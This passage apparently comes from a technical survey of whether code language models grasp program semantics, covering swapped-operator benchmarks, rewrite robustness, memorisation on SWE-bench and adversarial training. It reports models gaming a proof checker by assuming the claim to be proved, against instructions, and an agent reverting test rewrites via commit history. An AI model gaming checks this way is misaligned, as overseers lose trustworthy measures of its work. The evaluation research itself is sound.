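The remaining failures are better evidence of how the models reason. In one of GLM-5.3's proofs, one loop multiplied a number by the variable `factor` and the other multiplied it by 2. These agree only if `factor` is 2, and GLM left that fact out of its invariant. GPT-6-Luna more often had trouble connecting its claims. In 23 of its first responses, the solver confirmed every assumption but found that a step from one claim to the next did not hold, just as "y is even" can be true without supporting the next step.

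The models did not always catch such errors themselves. When shown individual claims from their own proofs, they agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time. But most of those claims were true, and the models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 that the solver had refuted.

### A benchmark with only equivalent pairs

Every pair in this study is equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would get a perfect verdict score. GPT-6.1-Sol's 100% and Qwen's 97% could come from a tendency to give that answer. A model that tended to answer "not equivalent", as GPT-4.1-nano did, would score very poorly even if it understood the programs. Interpreting the verdicts would require testing the same models on pairs that behave differently.

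This problem also affects the proof scores, though less. A model can assume the whole claim it was asked to prove, and the solver will confirm the assumption because the researchers kept only pairs whose equivalence it had already confirmed. The researchers told models not to use assumptions as a shortcut, yet 50 of Qwen's 80 accepted first proofs and 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 derived nothing about any statement in the programs.

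An assumption about a loop also gets a weaker check than an invariant, which covers any number of passes. The solver works with numbers of limited size and follows a loop for a fixed number of passes, initially between 10 and 80, so it could miss a difference that appears only later. GPT-6.1-Sol used the loop invariant rule in 77% of its accepted first proofs, compared with about 17% for Luna and Qwen.

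The 40% acceptance rate for Qwen is therefore misleading. It excludes badly formatted proofs, some of which may have contained sound ideas, and includes proofs that left the whole argument to the solver. Only 30 of Qwen's 200 first proofs were accepted and also derived some of the argument.

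## Do models notice when the meaning changes but the text hardly does?

In the equivalence tests, a model compared two programs. Researchers can also show it a single program with a small edit to the text that changes the right answer. This is the converse of a rewrite test, and it catches solvers like the imaginary one that recognised `count_above` under any name and answered from memory.

Both tests belong to a design with four cells:

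| | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Text nearly the same** | The same program again: a changed answer is random variation | Meaning-changing edit: an unchanged answer came from appearance or memory |
| **Text very different** | Equivalence-preserving rewrite: a changed answer came partly from something other than behaviour | Unrelated program: almost any solver changes its answer |

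Only behaviour-preserving rewrites and meaning-changing edits distinguish a solver that tracks behaviour from one that relies on the text. A model has to pass both tests, and after a meaning-changing edit it has to give the new correct answer, not just a different one.

What a program does on a given input depends on its code and on the language's rules, so a tester can change the behaviour by changing either one. The tester can edit the code, as in the change from `>` to `>=`, or change the rules, for example by announcing that `+` now subtracts. A model that ignores the announcement will keep answering by the ordinary rules.

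### Exchanging two built-in functions

The test with exchanged built-in functions by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, mentioned earlier, changes what familiar names mean without leaving Python. Its prompts look like this:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` prints and `print` measures length, so the function should continue with `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` is now wrong.

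The researchers took 1,000 functions with descriptions from 559 public code repositories. For each function, their software chose two built-ins that it used and wrote a line swapping them. This line made the original body wrong, and the correct body differed from it only in having the two names swapped. The researchers then measured which body a model rated as more likely.

The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, Meta's OPT, Salesforce's CodeGen and Google's FLAN-T5, most of them in several sizes. Accuracy was zero for every model. In the OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, larger models also had higher loss, a pattern called inverse scaling. The correlation between size and loss, both on logarithmic scales, was between 0.94 and 0.97. CodeGen and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. Codex improved with size, but only two Codex models were available.

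Accuracy was zero at every size, but the larger models were more confident in their wrong answers. A model that gives the wrong body 99% of the probability has twice the loss of one that gives it 90%.

That may be partly because these models' likelihoods reflect what people tend to write, and larger models better predict how ordinary code continues. But the researchers also showed four chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Two Anthropic models chose the correct version 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so these models favoured the familiar version.

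Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on later models. The closest parallel on the effect of model size comes from outside programming. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave physical constants and units new values and found that larger models did worse and were more often confidently wrong.

### Cutting a program at a reversed condition

Most edits to real code are less strange than swapping `len` and `print`. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) rewrote correct solutions to programming problems in ways that preserve behaviour. They ran each rewritten solution against the problem's tests, cut the original and the rewrite at the same place, and asked a model to complete both.

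The cut can turn a harmless rewrite into a change of meaning. Suppose a program adds the larger of two numbers to a total:

```python
if left > right:
    total += left
else:
    total += right
```

Negating the condition and swapping the branches leaves the whole program's behaviour unchanged, but the researchers cut the program off just after the condition. The model is given `if left > right:` in one version and `if left <= right:` in the other, so it should write the opposite branch next in the second. In a case like this, the code model StarCoder wrote the same continuation both times, so its second program was wrong.

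The other edits swapped independent statements, gave variables random names, shuffled the existing names among the variables, or renamed a variable from its second assignment onwards. The last edit tests whether a model tracks where a value comes from.

The researchers scored a model by how often it passed the tests for one version and failed them for the other, leaving out programs where it failed both. In the earlier example with 100 programs, 14 answers changed between right and wrong and 72 were right both times, so the score would be 14 out of 86, or 16%. Leaving out the programs where the model failed both makes this score higher than a flip rate over all programs, which would be 14% here.

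| Model | Reversed condition, basic problems | Reversed condition, contest problems | Random names, basic problems | Random names, contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21% | 29% | 14% | 17% |
| StarCoder | 21% | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| Code Llama 34B | 17% | 32% | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 15% | 6% | 11% |

The contest problems give the better estimate for reversed conditions because they provide 1,000 pairs rather than 103. On these problems, the largest Llama 2 model was much steadier than the smallest under renaming but hardly better when the condition was reversed. Swapping independent statements had the smallest effect, at most about 13% for any model.

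Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models lack an understanding of control flow and data flow, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. A score of 30% means that the model completed both versions correctly in the other 70% of the counted cases, which it could rarely have done unless the changed condition affected its output.

StarCoder's errors also depended on which operator the code contained. In its training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered its success rate by 17 points, while the reverse lowered it by 1.5. The pattern was the same for `==` and `!=` (13 points against 7) and for `<` and `>=` (5 against 0). These are only three pairs of operators, but the results agree with what Ahmed and colleagues found when GraphCodeBERT had to fill in a missing operator. These models seem to have learned how conditions relate to the code that follows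 them, and to have done so better for the conditions most common in their training data.

### Giving a language new rules

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of the programming language. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language with whole numbers, `if`, `while` and a few other commands. Each prompt contains the grammar, a full set of formal rules and a program, and the model must give the final value of every variable.

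In the swapped-meaning condition, the rules exchange `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". Here is a small example:

```c
int x;
x = (7 + 2);
if (x > 6) { x = (x + 1); } else { x = 0; }
```

Under ordinary rules, x becomes 9 and then 10. Under the swapped rules, `7 + 2` is 5. The condition `5 > 6` now means "5 is less than 6", which is true, so x becomes `5 + 1`, which is 4. A reader who remembers the new meaning of `+` but forgets the one for `>` will take the wrong branch and answer 0.

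The new-symbol condition replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, and the rules state what each letter does. A model has to look up what each letter means, but no habit from ordinary code leads it to a wrong answer.

The researchers first checked that the models could read the rules. They asked the models to pick a rule's description from five options, and also to pick the rule that matched a given description. Most models were nearly perfect, including on the altered rules.

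The rules were also written in two notations. Small-step rules each describe one small operation, such as replacing a variable with its value, while the K notation uses larger steps. These results are for 162 short programs adapted from human-written code. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its steps because the prompt asked for them, and the other models were reasoning models.

| Model | Ordinary, small-step | Swapped, small-step | Swapped, K | New symbols, small-step | New symbols, K |
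|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 3% | 2% | 27% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 3% | 21% | 77% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 7% | 71% | 86% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 41% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 79% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 94% |

Losses varied far more than the study's abstract suggests with its figure of up to 40 to 60 points. Under small-step rules, swapping meanings lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's score by 92 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by one. New symbols lowered scores much less than swapped meanings did for every reasoning model in the table except Gemini, whose score had barely dropped with swapped meanings.

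Writing out the steps did not help when meanings were swapped. When Llama 3.3 70B answered directly, it scored 25% under the ordinary rules and 5% under the swapped ones. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 77% under the ordinary rules and 2% under the swapped ones. It became much better at executing programs, but it still applied the ordinary rules when they had been swapped.

A model can score near zero even if it sometimes followed the new rules, because a single lapse can make its answer wrong. QwQ-32B's score also depended heavily on notation. It scored 7% with one notation and 71% with the other, on the same programs and with the same exchange of meanings.

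Altered rules barely affected the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on easy programs, but they lowered its scores substantially on longer ones. The benchmark includes random programs from a fuzzer, with a median length of nearly 800 lines. On these, the model scored 69% under ordinary small-step rules, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped meanings.

Another task asked for the complete trace, with every rule applied and every intermediate state in order. Only four models got any traces exactly right. The best score was 35%, which Gemini reached with both kinds of altered rules, swapped and new-symbol. It scored 32% with ordinary rules, so unfamiliar rules don't explain its low scores. The task mostly measures whether a model can write a long record without a mistake.

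### Predicting whether a program is valid

Perhaps models would follow altered rules better if they didn't have to trace a whole program. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* tests this with the same language. A model must judge whether a program will run without an error and, if it won't, name the rule it breaks. The researchers paired each of 491 valid programs with five faulty versions. One divides by zero, one takes a remainder with a divisor of zero, one uses an undeclared variable, and two put `break` or `continue` outside a loop.

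The scores under swapped meanings look much better than those for final values. With small-step rules, the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave correct answers for 71% of the short human-written programs, compared with 98% under ordinary rules. It had scored 3% in PLSemanticsBench.

But a model can do well on this test without applying the exchanged meanings. An undeclared variable or a misplaced `break` is an error whatever `+` means, and the exchange doesn't affect the remainder operator. Of the six kinds of program, only the one that divides by zero looks different. With `*` and `/` exchanged, its faulty expression reads `3045 * 0`, which seems harmless. A model that ignored the new rules could still be right about five-sixths of the programs, or 83%. No model scored above 81% under swapped meanings, though several scored 97% to 99% under ordinary rules. The study also reports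 that accuracy on division by zero fell under the exchange. That is roughly what one would expect if the models kept using the symbols' ordinary meanings.

The same reasoning explains an apparent contradiction between the two benchmarks. On the human-written programs, new symbols hurt performance more than swapped meanings this time, with a median drop of 32 points compared with 19. New symbols also replace the keywords, so a model has to work out which symbol means `break` before it can tell that a `break` is in the wrong place. The errors that models missed more often with new symbols were those involving `break` and `continue`.

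Some answers marked wrong were nearly right. For one five-line program, the distilled DeepSeek model correctly found that the program took a remainder after dividing by zero, but it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer counted as a failure.

### Flexibility or semantics?

Someone who has always read `+` as addition will make mistakes if told that it means subtraction for the next hour, but those mistakes wouldn't show that they had never known what `+` means. On this view, tests that swap the rules measure how well a model can suppress a habit, and knowing the ordinary meaning well might even make the task harder.

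The opposing view is that semantics is a set of rules, and that to know it is to be able to apply rules. A system that gets the right results only under the conventions it grew up with may have learned habits that happen to agree with the rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues add that programmers really do meet redefined operators. Python lets a class decide what `+` does to its objects:

```python
class Amount:
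    def __init__(self, n):
        self.n = n
    def __add__(self, other):
        return Amount(self.n - other.n)
```

Here `(Amount(10) + Amount(3)).n` is 7. A model that answered 13 would be wrong about ordinary Python, because Python evaluates `+` on these objects by calling `__add__`.

Like this example, exchanging `len` and `print` is ordinary Python, and the rule for assignment determines what the names mean afterwards. The objection about flexibility is therefore a weak defence of the models that failed that test. It is a strong objection to PLSemanticsBench, which replaces the language's rules. A Python interpreter can't adopt a rule that `+` means subtraction either, yet it tracks the behaviour of Python programs perfectly, so knowing a language's existing rules can't require the ability to adopt new ones.

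The results fit the habit explanation for the stronger models. The distilled DeepSeek model scored 77% with new symbols, so it could apply rules from a prompt. With familiar signs, it seems to have reverted to their usual meanings. GPT-4o-mini, however, lost more than half its accuracy even with new symbols, where it had no habit to overcome.

Success under altered rules is also limited evidence of understanding. A model could translate each new symbol back into the ordinary one, or each `+` into `-`, and then run the program as usual. This method is sensible and requires reading the rules correctly, but it doesn't require the model to work with an unfamiliar operation.

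### Newer models

The proof study by Wang and colleagues showed that the best models of late 2026 make few mistakes when they execute short programs in invented languages. When the programs already used unfamiliar operators, also reversing the conditions lowered GPT-6.1-Sol's accuracy at predicting outputs by only one point and Claude Opus 5.5's by three, but GLM-5.3's fell from 72% to 55%.

The models also listed the rules they had applied, and reversing the conditions reduced the accuracy of these lists more than that of the outputs. Average agreement with the correct rules fell from 97% to 78%, and for Opus from nearly 100% to 77%. Perhaps the models turned the reversed conditions back into ordinary ones and listed the rules for those. The reversed commands also had new names, `if_in` and `while_in`, which marked them as different. A `+` that subtracts has no such marker, so these results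 don't show how the same models would handle swapped meanings.

Models find it much harder to write programs in an unfamiliar language than to execute them. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than about 11%, and none solved any in Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. However, the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. A person could learn the eight commands of Brainfuck, another of the five, in a few minutes and still struggle for hours to sort a list with them.

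## Do rewrites change results on real bugs and repositories?

Most of the programs discussed so far fit on a screen or two, and the models usually had only the text to work from. Programmers more often want help finding a fault in a long file or fixing a bug somewhere in a large project. For the second task, they normally use an agent, which can search the project, read files and run code.

### Losing a fault the model had already found

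In *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, Haroon, Gill and colleagues (2025) planted faults in 670 Java and 637 Python programs averaging about 250 lines. A typical fault made a loop stop one step early or swapped `+` for `-`. Each model received a program and a description of what it should do, and had to name the faulty line. If the model succeeded, the researchers rewrote the faulty program and asked it again in a new conversation. The latest version of the study covers ten models and 750,013 tasks. After the rewrites, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found before.

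In one example, GPT-4o found a loop that stopped too early in a program for placing queens on a chessboard. The researchers then renamed `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a misleading comment that the function counts queens. After these changes, GPT-4o identified a harmless line elsewhere as the bug.

The 78% is hard to interpret because it covers only faults that the model found the first time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finding each of 100 faults on any attempt. It would find about 30 the first time. If it were asked again about those 30, with the programs unchanged, it would find about nine and miss 70%. A model that found the same 30 every time would miss none. First-round accuracy was often low (in the study's first version, GPT-4o found only 14% of the off-by-one faults in Python), so some of the successes were probably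 lucky. Haroon and colleagues don't describe a second run on the unchanged programs, which would have measured how often the model missed these faults by chance.

Noise can't explain all of these failures, though. In the first version, models found 43% of the Python faults again when the researchers applied a rewrite once per program, and 28% when they applied it eight times. Lucky first answers would lower both figures equally. The type of rewrite mattered too. In the latest version, models found 29% of the faults again after misleading renaming, 26% after misleading comments and 20% after added dead code.

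Reordering the functions in Java files lowered accuracy by 83%, even though it added no text and changed no names. The position of the fault may be the reason. About 60% of the faults that models located were in the first quarter of a program, and only 13% were in the last quarter. The faults kept after the first round were therefore mostly near the top, and reordering would tend to move them down. The scoring also compares line numbers, so a model that identified the faulty statement but gave the wrong line number would get no credit.

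### Vulnerability detectors

Programmers often copy vulnerable code with small changes, and a detector should still recognise the copy. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, made 48,182 rewritten versions of 23,144 C and C++ functions and tested several detectors on them. Negating a condition and swapping its branches lowered performance by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition into separate ones lowered it by only 1.3%.

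The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe functions cleared. Guessing scores 50%. The small detectors scored about 74% on the original functions, so a 15.8% loss would remove about half of their lead over guessing if it is a relative fall, or about two-thirds if it is a fall in percentage points.

Some of that loss may come from the choice of functions. The researchers applied each rewrite separately at every place where it fitted, so a function with ten conditions produced ten rewritten versions. The rewritten set therefore leans towards long functions with many branches, which may be harder to judge anyway. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because UniXCoder, a small pretrained model, lost only 0.1% on average across the four rewrites. It was the steadiest detector, though not the most accurate, and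 the researchers attribute its steadiness to a pretraining task that taught it to match related versions of code.

Replacing every variable name, parameter name and string with a placeholder lowered the detectors' balanced accuracy by only about 1%. The detectors missed more vulnerabilities but raised fewer false alarms, and the two changes partly offset each other.

### Did the model remember the fix?

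Recalled answers may have inflated GPT-5.2's score on *CRUXEval*. This problem, called contamination, can also affect tests on real bugs if a bug and its fix were in the model's training data. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in two collections of real Java bugs. Defects4J is old and widely copied, while GitBug-Java contains bugs from 2023.

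The researchers gave seven models the faulty function, a failing test and the resulting error. They prompted each model ten times with the original function and ten times with a rewritten one, using only rewrites that programmers would find natural, such as replacing a name with a synonym. On Defects4J, the success rate fell by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 15.98% (Llama 3.1 8B). The drops were smaller on GitBug-Java.

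They also measured how familiar each model was with the original code, using the negative log-likelihood of each token:

−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ based on the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 scores about 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 scores about 2.30, so familiar code has a low score. Rewrites tended to lower the models' results more on code that was more familiar to them, as we would expect if the models had memorised it.

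Other things could explain this correlation. Conventional code is also easy to predict, even for a model that has never seen it. And if models fix more of the familiar bugs before the rewrite, they have more fixes that can fail after it. The newer collection is not a perfect control, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in 2025 and could have been trained on bugs from 2023.

### Disguising a whole repository

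The same question arises for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from well-known Python projects. An agent receives the report and the project's code, and tests check whether its change solves the problem. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first checked what models could recall without seeing the code. They gave each model the task's identifier and a few pieces of the report, then added more pieces each round. Human judges found signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks for every model. On more than 18%, the model recalled part of the fix or its tests. The weaker signs included naming the right file, which someone who knew Django well might do without having seen the bug.

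The researchers then built SchrodingerRepo, which disguises a project in four ways, or levels:

1. A language model rewords the report, and a second one checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. A translator gives the project's own files, classes and functions new names.
3. A tool shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, keeping each definition ahead of any code that needs it when the file loads.
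4. An agent rewrites the code near the bug without fixing it.

For the renaming, the software splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too. Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same. Here are some of the changes to Django:

| Real name | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| `django/db/models/base.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py` |
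| `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` |
| `get_%s_display` | `render_%s_label` |

A translator changes names in the text the agent sees and leaves the files on disk unchanged. When the agent asks to open `anchor.py`, the translator opens `base.py` and changes the names in its text before showing it to the agent. It also translates the bug report and error messages so they still match the code. The translator records every replacement the agent has seen and reverses only those, so it doesn't alter a word the agent happened to write itself.

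The shuffled and rewritten code exists on disk, so the researchers ran the project's tests on it. Tests that passed before had to keep passing, and the tests for the bug had to keep failing, because a rewrite that accidentally fixed the bug would leave the agent nothing to do. People also reviewed 100 sampled tasks for each level. To save computing time, the third and fourth levels changed only code in or near the files that the real fix had changed.

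| Model | Original | Renamed | Reordered | Code rewritten | All four levels | Average actions, original → all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

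With all four levels of rewriting applied, the share of solved tasks fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest fall, Gemini's, is not comparable with the others because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming alone accounts for all of DeepSeek's loss and most of GPT-5.1's, but only a little over half of GPT-5.4-mini's. Rewording the report made almost no difference.

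Misleading new names could have caused some of the loss. `Ledger`, for example, suggests accounting, which has nothing to do with database queries. The study did not include a version with plain placeholder names for comparison.

### From 37 actions to 217

One of the tasks involves a bug in Django. If a class has a field called `status`, Django adds a method called `get_status_display()`, which returns a readable label. Django added its own version even when the programmer had already written one. The fix is to check first whether the method exists.

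With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/` and immediately found the two relevant files. It finished in 37 actions. In the disguised project, it listed directories and looked through source files and tests before finding the code that installs `render_%s_label`. It then read configuration files and built a small example to confirm what the code did. It submitted the same fix after 217 actions.

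DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini spent between 81.6% and 83.6% of their extra actions on moving around the project, searching, reading and trying out bits of code, and the rest on editing and testing. Agents may spend much of their time exploring anyway, so this share alone isn't evidence that their habits changed. The study stopped every run at 250 actions. The Django run came close to that limit, and some of the failures on disguised projects may have happened because the agent reached the limit while still searching.

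### The control on newer tasks

To check whether the disguise makes every task harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the fixes. It solved 17.27% of them whether the code was original or disguised. The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without changing the underlying difficulty. On this account, the lower scores on SWE-bench Verified reflect lost familiarity rather than a loss of understanding.

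The equal scores are weak support for that conclusion because they come from a single model that solved only 19 of 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved by about 24%. A proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The tasks that the model could solve may also have been the easy ones, where the report directly identifies the faulty code.

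The number of actions the model took and the amount of text it read are better evidence, because every task contributes to them. On the new tasks, the disguise raised actions by 8% and text read by 22%. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised them by 76% and 255% for the same model. If unfamiliar names made every project much harder to search, the new tasks should have shown larger increases.

"Familiarity" could still mean either that the model has memorised a particular fix or that it has learned how Django's code is organised, as an experienced contributor would. Only memorising fixes makes a benchmark score misleading about new bugs in the same project. The new tasks hint at the second kind of familiarity, because costs rose more in old and widely used projects even though the fixes were too recent to memorise. The model had presumably learned how those projects were laid out and could not use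 that knowledge once the code was disguised.

### Smaller rewrites and larger ones

The strongest control for noise comes from Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. For each of 54 tasks, they ran each agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. They tested four models in each of two agent programs, for a total of 17,280 runs. Each rewritten version combined three randomly chosen rewrites from a list of 14, including swapped branches, added dead code and renamed local variables. File and class names stayed the same.

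The share of solved tasks fell by at most 6.7 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant in six of the 16 reported combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result. The largest fall, for Claude Opus 4.5, came mostly from three of the 26 tasks in that test. By a rough calculation, the solve rate fell by nearly 40 points on each of those three and by two or three points on each of the others, so the average overstates the fall on a typical task.

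No model was consistently the least affected by the rewrites. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B had the smallest loss of the four models in one agent program (0.2 points) and the largest in the other (5.2 points). A model's robustness to rewrites may therefore depend on the agent program it runs in.

Agents also found ways around the test. MiniMax M2.5 saw in a project's history that the latest commit had made the code strange, and reverted it. A sensible programmer would do the same, but in such cases the test underestimated the effect of the rewrites.

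Scores can fall much further when a rewrite scatters information across a project. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) routed imports through chains of four extra files, placed near-copies beside the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files. Eight models solved an average of 66.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before the rewrites and 49.8% after, and the average number of files they opened rose from under five to about 13. A human programmer would also need to open more files, and might edit a near-copy by mistake. These rewrites preserve behaviour but make the job longer, as control-flow flattening did for short functions, so the lower score is weak evidence about whether the models can understand the code once they find it.

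### Does an agent that can run code need to understand it?

Rewrites hurt the agents above far less than the models that had to find planted faults from the text. This may be because an agent can run a program instead of predicting its output. But the studies also used different models, tasks and rewrites, and Haroon and colleagues counted only faults that the model had already found. To measure how much running code helps, a study would need to give the same agent the same rewritten projects with and without the ability to run code, and none of these studies did.

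DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that running code helps. On the disguised projects, 31% of its extra actions were short runs to see how code behaved, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4-mini, which mostly read and searched. DeepSeek failed 8% of the tasks it had previously solved, while GPT-5.4-mini failed 24%. But DeepSeek was also the stronger agent from the start and took more actions of every kind, so a comparison of these two models can't show whether running code made the difference.

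An agent that can run code still has to understand what the code does. To catch the `>=` error in `count_above`, it has to think of trying a list that contains the limit and then interpret the result. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, Kimi K2.5 ran the right test after its edit, and the test failed. The failing code contained a piece of text that a rewrite had split in two without changing its value. The agent wrongly blamed the split for the failure, decided that its own edit was fine, and submitted a wrong fix.

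An agent that reaches the same fix with more work still passes the usual invariance test. In the Django run, the agent worked out from unfamiliar code what it would otherwise have found through familiar names. That is evidence of some understanding, just as a student who takes longer over a badly named function but gets it right has still understood it. The extra work is also evidence that the agent's quicker route depended on the names.

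However, extra cost can also come from reading more text. Mahmud and colleagues found that costs rose by up to 23% on tasks the agents still solved, partly because the agents took in more text at each step. Dead code makes files longer, and longer files cost more to read even when the agent understands them well. Renaming adds little text, so the extra searching in the disguised projects is a better sign of lost familiarity. A company's private code is also new to a model, although its names usually describe what the code does. An agent's speed on the original Django is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to use on private code.

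## Does training on rewrites or on execution teach semantics?

Public code rarely includes two versions of the same function side by side, and it almost never records the values of variables while a program runs. Defenders of code models can therefore blame the failures on the training data. If a model changes its answer after a renaming, its training may never have required it to learn that names don't affect behaviour, and suitable training could teach it that.

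A model trained on renamed programs may handle renaming without having learned semantics. It may only have learned to ignore names, or to handle the names that one tool produces. If the training taught it to work from what programs do, it should also handle kinds of rewrite that were absent from training, such as loops written in a different form. It should also still detect when `>` becomes `>=`, since a model rewarded only for giving the same answer might learn to do so even when the program's behaviour changes.

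### Training against the worst rewrite

The simplest remedy, augmentation, adds rewritten programs to the training data and keeps their original labels. Adversarial training looks for the rewrite that currently does the most damage. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, wrote the goal as

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

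Here w is the network's weights, x is a program, y is the right answer, L is the loss, Qᵏ is the set of all chains of k rewrites, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the chain that makes the loss largest, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

An exact search would be too slow to repeat throughout training, so the researchers rewrote each program in advance and left one name blank, such as the name of a variable declared in dead code. During training, they used gradients to choose a name for the blank, much as Yefet and colleagues had done in their attack. They trained only on single rewrites (k = 1), drawn from eight kinds.

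These are F1 scores for predicting method names on one Java collection, before and after an attack that applies the single most damaging rewrite. Seq2seq is a network that reads code as a sequence of word pieces.

| Training | seq2seq, original | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, original | code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 | 24.6 |
| Augmentation with random rewrites | 38.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
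| Adversarial | 40.7 | 32.0 | 43.6 | 31.6 |

Adversarial training helped both networks and did not lower their scores on ordinary code. It also helped against longer chains of rewrites. On another Java collection, chains of five rewrites lowered the score of an ordinarily trained seq2seq network from 32.3 to 9.8, but that of an adversarially trained one only from 37.8 to 29.7. However, the chains used the same eight rewrites as the training, so this result does not show that the networks could handle new kinds of rewrites.

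*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) used the same kind of objective for predicting types in JavaScript and TypeScript, with less success. It counted a prediction as robust if a long search through type-preserving edits never produced a wrong answer. Across five networks, adversarial training alone raised the share of robust predictions by between 0 and 7 percentage points. Bielik and Vechev attribute the limited gain to the networks using the entire program for every prediction, so that an edit anywhere can change the answer.

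To solve this problem, they let a network abstain when its confidence was low, and cut its connections to parts of the program that a prediction doesn't need. For example, knowing the function's name and that it takes two arguments may be enough to predict the type of `parseInt(hex, radix)`. With these additions, the robust share for one graph network rose to 67.0%, from 52.1% with ordinary training and 57.9% with adversarial training alone. In a stricter setting, where the networks abstained on about 70% of cases, they were right on almost all the rest. The remaining errors involved code structures that neither the training programs nor the edits had covered.

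### Six detectors and eleven rewrites

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran the test that those two studies lacked. They took six detectors based on pretrained models, including CodeBERT, and eleven ways of rewriting a function, such as renaming it, reordering its parameters, or adding comments or dead code. For each rewrite, they trained a copy of each detector on functions altered that way. They then tested every copy on functions altered by the same rewrite and by each of the others.

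The table averages the results over detectors and rewrites. The changes are in points, relative to a detector trained and tested on unaltered code.

| | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered code | 65.7 | 87.2 |
| Only the test functions rewritten | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same rewrite in training and testing | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different rewrites in training and testing | −3.2 | −5.9 |

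The detectors recovered most of their lost performance when they were trained on the same rewrite used to test them, but those trained on a different rewrite did slightly worse on average than those trained on none.

The average losses look small partly because they include harmless changes such as extra spaces. Under the most damaging rewrite, which adds a function and a call to it, one detector lost 18.1 points. The rewritten functions replaced the originals in training, so a copy trained with an added comment in every function had no training examples without that comment. That could explain why the copies trained on rewrites did worse than the ones with ordinary training.

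Risse and Böhme also trained on a random mixture of rewrites, leaving out only the one they used for testing. This recovered some of the lost performance, but less than training on the tested rewrite did. This is some evidence that training on varied rewrites helps, but three of the ten basic rewrites add or remove comments, so the mixture often included a rewrite similar to the omitted one.

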